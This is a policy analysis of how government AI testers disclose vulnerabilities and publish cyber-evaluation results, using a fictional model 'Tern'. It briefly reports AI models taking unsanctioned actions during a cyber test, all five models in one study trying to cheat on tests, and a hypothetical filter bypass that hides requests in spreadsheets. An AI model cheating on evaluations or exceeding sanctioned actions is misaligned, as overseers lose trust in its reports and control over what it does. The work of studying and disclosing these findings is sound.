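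A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic use for some of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. These agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second affected developer. A government agreement could have the same defect. Marlow may dislike its tester helping a competitor, but it would get the same warning if the tester found the weakness in the competitor's model first.

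### How findings reached OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published on 12 September 2025, describes two new vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. The vulnerabilities could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported both immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

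Between May and August 2025, AISI and OpenAI met about once a week to work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with product changes, better enforcement of its policies and further training of its filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily communication channels during critical phases. After one discovery, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only patching the weakness.

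Frequent contact gets weaknesses fixed sooner, but more people hear about them before they are fixed, often in calls that leave no record. A tester can limit this by giving each finding a number and referring to it only by that number outside the technical meetings.

The public learned about this work mainly from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI gave a repair time for CAISI's two findings but none for AISI's reports, and neither company said how many findings were still unfixed. Anthropic mentioned a recent jailbreak that it was still using to improve its safeguards, so a developer can evidently disclose a weakness before it has finished responding. The accounts are good evidence that private reporting led to repairs. But both companies had reasons to present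 the work as a success, and a tester could provide a more complete account by publishing its own count of findings and repair times.

### From confirmation to publication

Ten days earlier, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considered how far the usual methods for handling software flaws could work for AI safeguards. It mainly concerned public programmes for reporting ways around the safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post recommended a clear scope, an internal review before the programme opens, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. It also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds that developers need mature security and disclosure processes first, or they may mishandle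 what they receive.

The post left some hard questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used and how to handle attacks that work on several models. A government tester has to answer these questions case by case. It should confirm each finding, restrict access to it, rate its severity, notify whoever can fix it, agree a deadline, test the fix, and then publish the finding or explain the delay.

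To confirm a finding, a second tester reproduces it from written instructions on an isolated machine. This matters more when the finding comes from an AI model. Much of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and selected partners use its models to find software flaws. By November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low severity. Testers can also dismiss a finding too quickly. CAISI first thought the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities were useless to attackers, but further analysis produced an attack that worked about half the time.

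The tester then restricts the details to the people working on the finding. If Tern runs on Marlow's servers, Marlow's logs may also contain details of the library flaw, so Marlow needs to restrict access in the same way and promise not to use what it learns.

Severity depends on how much harm an attacker could do, how easily, and to how many people. Finders tend to give higher ratings than owners. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, mentions an analysis in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports themselves, often by unpublished standards, and have an incentive to understate severity. The tester should therefore record its own rating next to the developer's and note any advantages it had over a real attacker. AISI knew details of OpenAI's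 safeguards and did not have to worry about account bans, so some of its successful attacks would have been much harder for a criminal.

A flaw's severity rating can determine whether the tester can report it privately. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts since 26 October 2026, because it was receiving so many. A tester who underrates a flaw in curl could end up publishing it before there is a fix.

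Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days to fix a vulnerability, with a possible 14-day extension if they are making progress, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities. A short deadline pressures slow vendors but may lead to a bad fix. For a jailbreak in a model that is already public, 90 days would be far too long, because the developer can often respond in days.

The tester should try to break the fix before accepting it, particularly if AI wrote it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, and sometimes changed how the software behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better, but rerunning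 the original attack and looking for variations takes little effort in any case.

A tester can still show that it is doing its job if a fix is late. Anthropic's public ledger lists a hash of each finding, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies software in an enclave. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds a severity rating, and it adds the project's name once the disclosure period ends. Readers can then check that the published details match the original hash. A government tester could use the same method to prove when it recorded a flaw, although a hash cannot prove that the tester listed every flaw it found.

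### One flaw and three vendors

Suppose nobody maintains the library that Tern examined, but three fictional vendors each keep a copy of it in their products. Alder runs cloud services, Birch makes office routers and Cedar makes hospital monitors. The tester's deadline is 90 days after it notifies the vendors, with a possible 14-day extension.

| Day | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
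| −3 | Tern finds the flaw, and a tester reproduces it without Tern | Nothing |
| −1 | The tester rates the flaw critical and identifies the three vendors | A hash and a date |
| 0 | The tester notifies all three vendors within an hour | That the tester has reported a critical flaw |
| 20 | Alder repairs its own servers | Nothing new |
| 62 | Birch finishes an update, but the tester finds that it leaves one route open | Nothing new |
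| 82 | Birch's second version passes; Cedar asks for 14 more days to test patient safety | Nothing new |
| 90 | The tester grants the extension | That one critical finding is late, and the new deadline |
| 97 | Birch detects an attack on a customer and releases its update; Cedar tells hospitals which feature to switch off | The affected products and how to protect them |
| 103 | Cedar releases its update | That all three vendors have a fix |
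| 133 | The tester publishes a technical report | How the flaw worked |

Alder can act on day 20 without revealing the flaw because outsiders cannot see the code on its servers. Birch has to send its update to customers, and an attacker who compares the old and new versions can work out what changed. That would put Cedar's hospitals at risk. But while Birch waits, its own customers have no protection against anyone who has already found the flaw.

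A rough calculation can help Birch decide whether to release the update early. Suppose that while Birch waits, there is a 0.2% chance each day that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Over the 22 days from day 82 to day 104, the total chance is 1 − 0.998²², or about 4%, and an attack could hit both companies' devices. Suppose that releasing the update protects Birch's customers at once but raises the daily chance to 5%. The total chance is then 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%, but only Cedar's devices are at risk. If all devices matter equally, Birch should release early if it has more than about 15 times as many devices as Cedar.

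The percentages are invented, customers rarely install updates at once, and one hospital monitor may matter more than a hundred routers. Even so, the example shows that neither waiting for the slowest vendor nor releasing every fix immediately is always right. The vendors should also agree on day 0 that evidence of an attack ends the wait, so that nobody has to negotiate this on day 97.

If Tern is still unreleased when the flaw becomes public, the notice should not credit the model, because doing so would reveal information about its release.

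### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

An intelligence agency may not want a flaw fixed, because a flaw that nobody else knows about can let it into a foreign ministry's computers. But leaving the flaw unfixed exposes everyone else who uses the same software, including hospitals in the agency's own country. The United States and Britain both have formal processes for weighing these interests, which officials call equities.

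The White House published the current rules of the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. When a flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, an agency submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat informs the other agencies, and interested agencies have five business days to say whether they agree with the proposal to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. An interagency board settles disputes, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include intelligence agencies and the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, the danger to users, and the effects on companies and foreign relations. If they keep a flaw secret, they must reconsider it every year.

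A law passed in 2019 requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress's intelligence committees each year how many flaws went through the process, how many the government disclosed, and how many it excluded from review. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number known to have a patch. For the 2023 fiscal year, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, including ten it had withheld in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still withholding, so the public cannot tell whether 39 was most of the total or a small part.

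GCHQ published Britain's Equities Process in 2018, which starts from the position that disclosing flaws is in the national interest. Technical experts consider each flaw first, and a board takes the cases they cannot settle. The head of the NCSC chairs a committee that sits above the board. GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps secret at least once a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, oversees the process and reports annually to the prime minister, who lays the report before Parliament after removing sensitive material. No rule requires GCHQ to publish how many flaws it keeps secret. The NCSC, which helps AISI with security and disclosure, is part of GCHQ.

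The conflict of interest is greater in the United States, because the NSA tests covered frontier models, runs the equities secretariat and exploits software flaws to collect intelligence. If Tern finds a flaw on an NSA network, people who want to exploit the flaw may hear about it before anyone who can fix it. The conflict could also distort the test, since an agency might keep Tern searching foreign software for flaws long after it has measured the model's abilities.

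There is no public evidence that the NSA has withheld a flaw found in a model test, and the agency sometimes discloses valuable ones. In January 2020, for example, it publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. Its experts are also well placed to judge how dangerous a flaw is. Still, Marlow and the library's users cannot check what happens to a particular finding.

AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because another model may soon find whatever Tern found. VulnCheck noticed several flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that others found them independently. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own, so the ledger's many duplicates are not evidence that other people are finding the same flaws, although VulnCheck treats them as such. How quickly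 a secret flaw loses its value is therefore still uncertain.

A sensible rule would require testers to report every flaw to the software's owner within a week unless the equities board decides otherwise in writing. The testers should not work for the people who would exploit the flaw, and the programme should publish yearly totals of flaws found, disclosed and kept secret. Marlow's agreement also needs care, because the American rules recognise that agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses. A badly drafted confidentiality clause could therefore prevent disclosure of a flaw that both sides want fixed.

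### The clearinghouse and trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 created another place to send software flaws. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the national cyber director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, coordinate repairs, and keep different teams from scanning the same software.

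The White House launched the AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the programme coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. A month later, Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

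A clearinghouse could have told Marlow's tester whether a fourth vendor used the library. But a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a very attractive target for spies. Gold Eagle would be safer if it held only product names, severity ratings and contacts, while finders and vendors kept the technical details. The order also sets no rule on whether flaws reported to the clearinghouse enter the equities process. Until the government clarifies this, a company has good reason to hesitate before giving details to a body the NSA helped form.

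Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software fixes between vendors since 1988 and publishes advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to CERT/CC. This arrangement involves intelligence agencies less, but it works only if developers choose to respond.

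Under section 3(b)(iii) of the order, developers and the government choose "trusted partners" that will get covered frontier models before general release, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Early access lets a bank or power company find and fix its own flaws first, but it also lets the partner find flaws in a competitor's software, or in products used by organisations that were not chosen. The order separately promises to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but it contains no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

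The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what a partner does. It also objects that the NSA both sets the classified threshold for covered models and decides which models pass it. It therefore proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on government sponsors, and the NSA is part of the department that would appoint them. They would therefore be a better check on technical mistakes than on the NSA's conflict of interest.

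Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners would reveal very little about any model. The criteria could require partners to run an essential service, secure their access, and report flaws they find in other people's software. Unsuccessful applicants could then challenge the decision, and the public could see whether partners were chosen for more than their connections.

### More reports than repairs

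A disclosure process, however good, depends on people having time to fix the flaws. In November 2026, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in early September. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and Anthropic had yet to report 193 more.

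The ledger understates the number of repairs. On its dashboard for the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. Cornelißen compared the two sources, found that the 217 were part of the 629, and noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The ledger had also more than doubled in length since September, so many maintainers' 90 days had probably not yet passed. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft fixed in their own software.

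Checking findings takes time. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The 94.2% accuracy rate on Anthropic's dashboard covers only findings that outside security firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers may never fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. This gets information to maintainers sooner but leaves them to sort out the mistakes.

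Government testers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If Tern searches real software for ten days, the tester may have to keep hundreds of unfixed flaws secret for months. Testing Tern on old software with known flaws would create no new secrets, but the model may have read about those flaws in training, and its score would then overstate its ability. A better compromise is to use a limited amount of real software whose maintainers have agreed to receive reports, and to stop once the tester can judge Tern's ability. The tester should also set aside staff to confirm and report the flaws before the search begins, because that work will continue long after Marlow has cancelled the keys.

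## Publishing results on a named model

Once the tester has Tern's scores and transcripts and has reported the flaws, it must decide what to tell the public. A report that names Tern helps customers decide whether to use the model and lets other experts challenge the tester's methods, but it can also help attackers and Marlow's rivals. The harm depends on which details the report includes, so the tester should consider each kind of detail separately.

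### What each part of a report reveals

| Content | What it helps a reader judge | What an attacker or rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result | Whether Tern can do something dangerous at all | A reason to try to misuse it |
| Success rate and number of runs | Whether the result was luck | Very little |
| Cost and time | Who could afford the attack | A budget estimate; a hint of how efficient Tern is |
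| Test conditions | Whether the result applies outside the test | Little, unless they describe a real network |
| Task details | Whether the task was hard and realistic | Material for training a model to pass; sometimes a recipe |
| Transcripts | Whether Tern did what the tester claims | Working attacks, and answers a rival could train on |
| Safeguard design | Whether the protection would stop new attacks | Ideas for getting around it or copying it |
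| Attack method | How much skill the attack took | The attack itself, until someone fixes the weakness |

Readers can learn most of what they need from the overall result, success rate, cost and test conditions, which give attackers little help. Transcripts and attack methods are more useful to attackers, since few customers will read hundreds of pages of commands but a criminal can copy them. Task details are harder to decide on because publishing them lets other researchers repeat the test but also lets developers train on it. A tester can therefore describe a task in general terms while it is in use and publish the rest when it retires the task.

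Some of these figures, such as the cost of a run, mean little without the success rate. If each run costs $168 whether or not it succeeds, and only three in ten succeed, an attacker should expect to pay $168 ÷ 0.3, or $560, for one success.

### Named reports from 2024 to summer 2026

AISI and its American counterpart published two joint reports on named models in late 2024, one on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. The American testers reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. Other researchers could repeat that test, but a model might have seen the answers in training. The British testers also used private challenges, which avoid this problem but which outsiders cannot check. In the Sonnet report, the American testers said they had got past the model's safeguards in most cases.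 That result was unwelcome for Anthropic, but publishing it gave attackers almost nothing new because the jailbreaks used were already public.

In April 2026 AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to CyberScoop, AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of taking over small, weakly defended networks. The model failed a second test, on a simulated industrial cooling tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems. AISI therefore pointed out that the failure did not show that AI was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Without that explanation, the result would have been falsely reassuring.

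Other governments can use a report like this because it names the model. On 30 April the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cited it in advice to Australian organisations. The centre repeated AISI's finding that Mythos was the first model to chain individual tasks into a complete intrusion, although it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves.

A model's name does not fully identify what AISI tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also solved the cooling tower test three times, which no earlier model had managed, so it probably was better. The same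 article reports three completions in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while gentic.news reports two. AISI may have tested GPT-5.5 again, or one outlet may have made a mistake. A version number and test date next to every score would help settle such questions.

Readers also need the number of runs for each model. The AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 (8%) of the 122 runs in its July incident. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reported that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, and the other models together in one of 79, so the overall rate would be of very little use to someone choosing between models.

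### The December 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI published its most detailed recent example on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it repeated this in the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so that readers would not think the results described the public versions.

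"Every completed run" excludes GPT-6 Astra's last run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped. The model had succeeded in its other 11 runs, so its success rate would have been 92% even if AISI had counted the stopped run as a failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would achieve them about one time in 20.

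*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test in detail. The network, Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its defences included single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, and automated protection on each machine. The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no login for it. They had to recover the hash of an administrator's password in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

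GPT-6.2 Astra's median run also used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, which readers can compare with OpenAI's prices. Readers can also compare the published median time with the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which uses a time that is only a third of the median and may describe the fastest run.

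AISI disclosed the limits of the test. No human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. On the other hand, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' results.

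The most important limitation was AISI's own mistake, a misconfigured router that let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a favourable position, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI disclosed the mistake, although it could have hidden it by calling the router settings confidential. The disclosure made the headline result less impressive but much easier to interpret.

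Judging by AISI's summary and Zorz's account, AISI withheld the full transcripts, the tools the models built, working details of the models' new techniques, the files needed to rebuild the network, and the design of OpenAI's safeguards. Most of these omissions are easy to justify. The techniques might work against real companies, developers could train models on a copy of the network, and the safeguards were off anyway.

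The case for withholding every transcript is weaker. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and devised new techniques, but outsiders cannot check how original this work was without seeing it. AISI could publish harmless extracts or let an independent expert read the transcripts and report whether they support that claim.

### Redactions that readers can assess

Redaction means removing specific content from a document that is otherwise released. Readers can assess a redacted report if the tester marks each gap, gives its category and the reason for it, and says whether the missing text could change the conclusion. The tester should also let an independent person read the full version.

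SB 53, a transparency law California passed in 2025, requires some of this from developers. It lets them redact the safety documents it makes them publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. The redaction rule does not require them to say whether the missing text affects the conclusion, or to show that text to an outsider. The rule doesn't bind government testers, although they could easily adopt it. The US Freedom of Information Act generally requires federal agencies to mark each deletion and cite the exemption when they release requested records, but this duty does not cover reports they publish on their own initiative.

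The best evidence on independent readers comes from METR, a non-profit rather than a government body. Developers let METR read confidential documents, and it tells the public how much the missing parts matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compares the public and full versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might secretly undermine people's work. It considers how much Anthropic cut, whether the company's stated reasons were right, whether the cuts were fair to the public, and whether any missing text affected METR's disagreements with the company.

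Anthropic had made five cuts, each with a footnote. It labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, an error no ordinary reader could have spotted. METR considered all five cuts reasonable overall, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR (2025) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report.

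Public reports can also omit information without marking a redaction. Anthropic told METR privately that a scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that one experiment had methodological problems. The public report left out both facts without marking a gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a report with no redactions for METR to check, but much of that report's argument rested on internal tests and a survey that Anthropic only summarised. A government tester should therefore mark any conclusion that depends on unpublished evidence, even if it has redacted nothing.

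Two sets of METR findings from autumn 2026, both on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), show how much difference withheld evidence can make. Anthropic published the report in August in redacted form, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but said that it had made no cuts and that they had not changed any conclusions.

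The November case was more serious. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

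Readers of that assessment know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public loses more from these redactions because other experts are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous.

One difference between the public and private versions is specific enough to judge. The public version matched Anthropic's central estimate of how much its research had sped up, but left out its doubt that the figure was high enough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review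 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. A statement about redactions should therefore also tell readers if a cut makes a conclusion sound more certain than it is.

Such a statement can be short. Sato, who worked on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed three kinds of material it had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of the cuts had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used one sentence for four companies, stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

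An independent reader also adds another place where secrets could leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A government tester can reduce this risk by having the reader work in its office and take no copies. The reader could come from a public audit body, such as Britain's National Audit Office, with technical help if needed. Neither the tester nor the developer should be able to block the reader's verdict, though either could ask the reader to remove secrets from it.

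### When to publish

If the tester published on day 28, before Marlow had announced Tern, rivals and traders would learn from the report that a launch was near. But a report published months after launch would come too late to help the first customers decide whether to use Tern, or how carefully.

The 2024 joint reports came out about four weeks after the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about two weeks after the release of o1. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview faster, about a week after Anthropic's announcement, when only selected organisations had access. In December, by contrast, OpenAI's customers already had both Astra models. The report could still help people who had never considered buying either model, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre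 used it to urge organisations to reassess their defences.

Some delay is hard to avoid. Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 hours each would take 21 days in sequence, although a tester can run several at once. An independent check takes longer. METR's November verdict on Anthropic's July models came 113 days after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had newer models. But testers can move quickly when most of the information is their own. The AI Security Institute reported on the July incident seven days after discovering it.

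A staged launch makes it easier to time publication. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying customers over the following days. Once a developer has announced a model in this way, its existence is no longer release information, though most customers are still waiting for access.

Marlow's tester could therefore publish a one-page result on the day of the announcement and the full report within a month. The one-page result should include the number of runs and the most important limitations, because journalists may never return to the subject. The tester can withhold details of any unfixed weakness until it is repaired. The agreement should also set a final publication date, perhaps six months after the test, in case Marlow never launches Tern. Otherwise the company could use a dangerous model internally for years while the report stayed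 secret.

### One paragraph before and after redaction

Suppose the tester's full report contains this paragraph:

> We tested the release version of Tern with its safeguards turned off. It took control of our simulated company network in seven of ten runs, at a median cost of $240. In two of those seven runs, it got in through an unfixed flaw in the way Birch's routers check software updates. An error in our network settings made the first step easier than we intended in all ten runs. We then turned the safeguards on. Our testers got past them in three of 40 attempts by hiding the request in a spreadsheet, which Marlow's filter searched only for keywords. Marlow has changed the filter, and all 40 of our repeat attempts failed. Marlow plans to offer selected banks a version without these safeguards in May.

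On the day Marlow announces Tern, the public gets this version:

> We tested the release version of Tern with its safeguards turned off. It took control of our simulated company network in seven of ten runs, at a median cost of $240. In two of those runs it got in through an unfixed flaw in [cut A, seven words]. We then turned the safeguards on. Our testers got past them in three of 40 attempts by [cut B, six words], [cut C, seven words]. Marlow has changed the filter, and all 40 of our repeat attempts failed. An error in our network settings made the first step easier than we intended in every run. [Cut D, one sentence.]

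The tester prints this table underneath:

| Cut | Category and reason | Could it change the conclusion? | When the text returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vulnerability information: customers have no fix yet | No; Tern also succeeded in five runs without this flaw | After the fix or the disclosure deadline |
| B | Vulnerability information: the trick may work on other companies' models | No; the success rate is public | When the other developers have had time to respond |
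| C | Model information: it describes how Marlow's filter works | Yes; it affects how far readers should trust the repair | When Marlow replaces the filter |
| D | Release information: Marlow has not announced this version | Not the test results, but it affects who could misuse Tern | When Marlow announces the version |

The network error stays in the published results because removing it would protect only the tester. The price and success rates also stay, since readers need them and attackers gain little from them.

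Cut C is the most debatable. A filter that searches spreadsheets only for keywords may miss many other tricks, and 40 failed repeats of one trick do not show that Marlow has dealt with the rest. The tester could replace the deleted passage with "which Marlow's filter checked less thoroughly than ordinary text". Readers would know that the weakness might extend beyond one trick, although an attacker would also get a small hint. If Marlow objects to that wording, the independent reader can examine the new filter and state publicly whether the repair covers the general weakness or only the attack the tester tried.

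## Publishing results without naming the developer

Even a heavily redacted report on Tern reveals which model the tester examined. If Marlow will not accept that, the tester can publish the results without naming the model or its developer, which is called anonymised reporting. Anonymous results can show how fast AI is improving, but they rarely help a customer choose between products. They also protect developers less than they seem to, because outsiders can often work out the missing names.

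### Three ways to leave out the names

The tester can give each model a pseudonym, such as a colour, letter or code name. Readers can still see how much the models differ and, if each model keeps the same pseudonym throughout the report, whether the most capable one has the weakest safeguards. But a reader who recognises a model from one result will then know which other results belong to it.

Grouped results combine several models in one figure, such as an average score. This hides individual models better, but it can also hide a serious problem. If nine models never help with a biological weapon and a tenth always does, the average rate is 10%, and readers can't tell that one model always helps.

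A trend line plots results over time, usually by release date. Some follow the average, and others follow the best score so far. A best-so-far line hides the scores below it, but each upward step is a single model's score, so the strongest models get the least protection. Their developers may welcome being identified on a coding test, but probably not on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

### Colours in 2024, trends in 2025

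In May 2024 AISI published results for five language models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It had tested them in April, when all five were already on the market, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. The pseudonyms therefore did not protect any release information.

AISI's post reported results for each model under a colour name. Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions when AISI made no attempt to get around its safeguards. It also completed under 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. Yellow gave incomplete answers to science questions more often than the other models or human experts. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but its post did not explain why it withheld the names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that the public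 also did not know whether AISI had tested the latest versions, so even a customer who identified Green could not tell whether its developer had since fixed its safeguards.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly with companies and other parts of government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Most of the charts of model abilities plot scores against release dates, with a line marking the best score so far. They show, for example, that models' success rate on cyber tasks suited to people with under a year's experience rose from less than 9% in late 2023 to 50%.

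A few charts replace names with letters or numbers. In one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a working jailbreak for "Model A" and over seven hours for "Model B", which came out six months later. Another compares recent models from two developers. Finding a jailbreak took 30 minutes for the model from "Provider 1" and about ten times as long for the one from "Provider 2".

This time AISI explained that it left out names because it wanted to illustrate broad trends, "not to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". That is a good reason to leave names off the trend lines, which do not need them, but a poor one for the jailbreak charts, which compare specific models and developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gave transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing the report, but did not explain the missing names.

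"Model A" appears in charts on jailbreaks, self-replication and persuasion, and AISI does not say whether it is the same model each time. This makes models harder to re-identify than when they were labelled by colour, but it also stops readers from comparing one model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards.

AISI promised regular editions of the report, but its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 does not include a second one, so no later edition has changed the practice. AISI often names models in other publications, even when the results are unflattering. Its July 2026 study of cheating in cyber tests found that all five models it covered, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, had tried to cheat. CyberScoop listed all five by name, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gave a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

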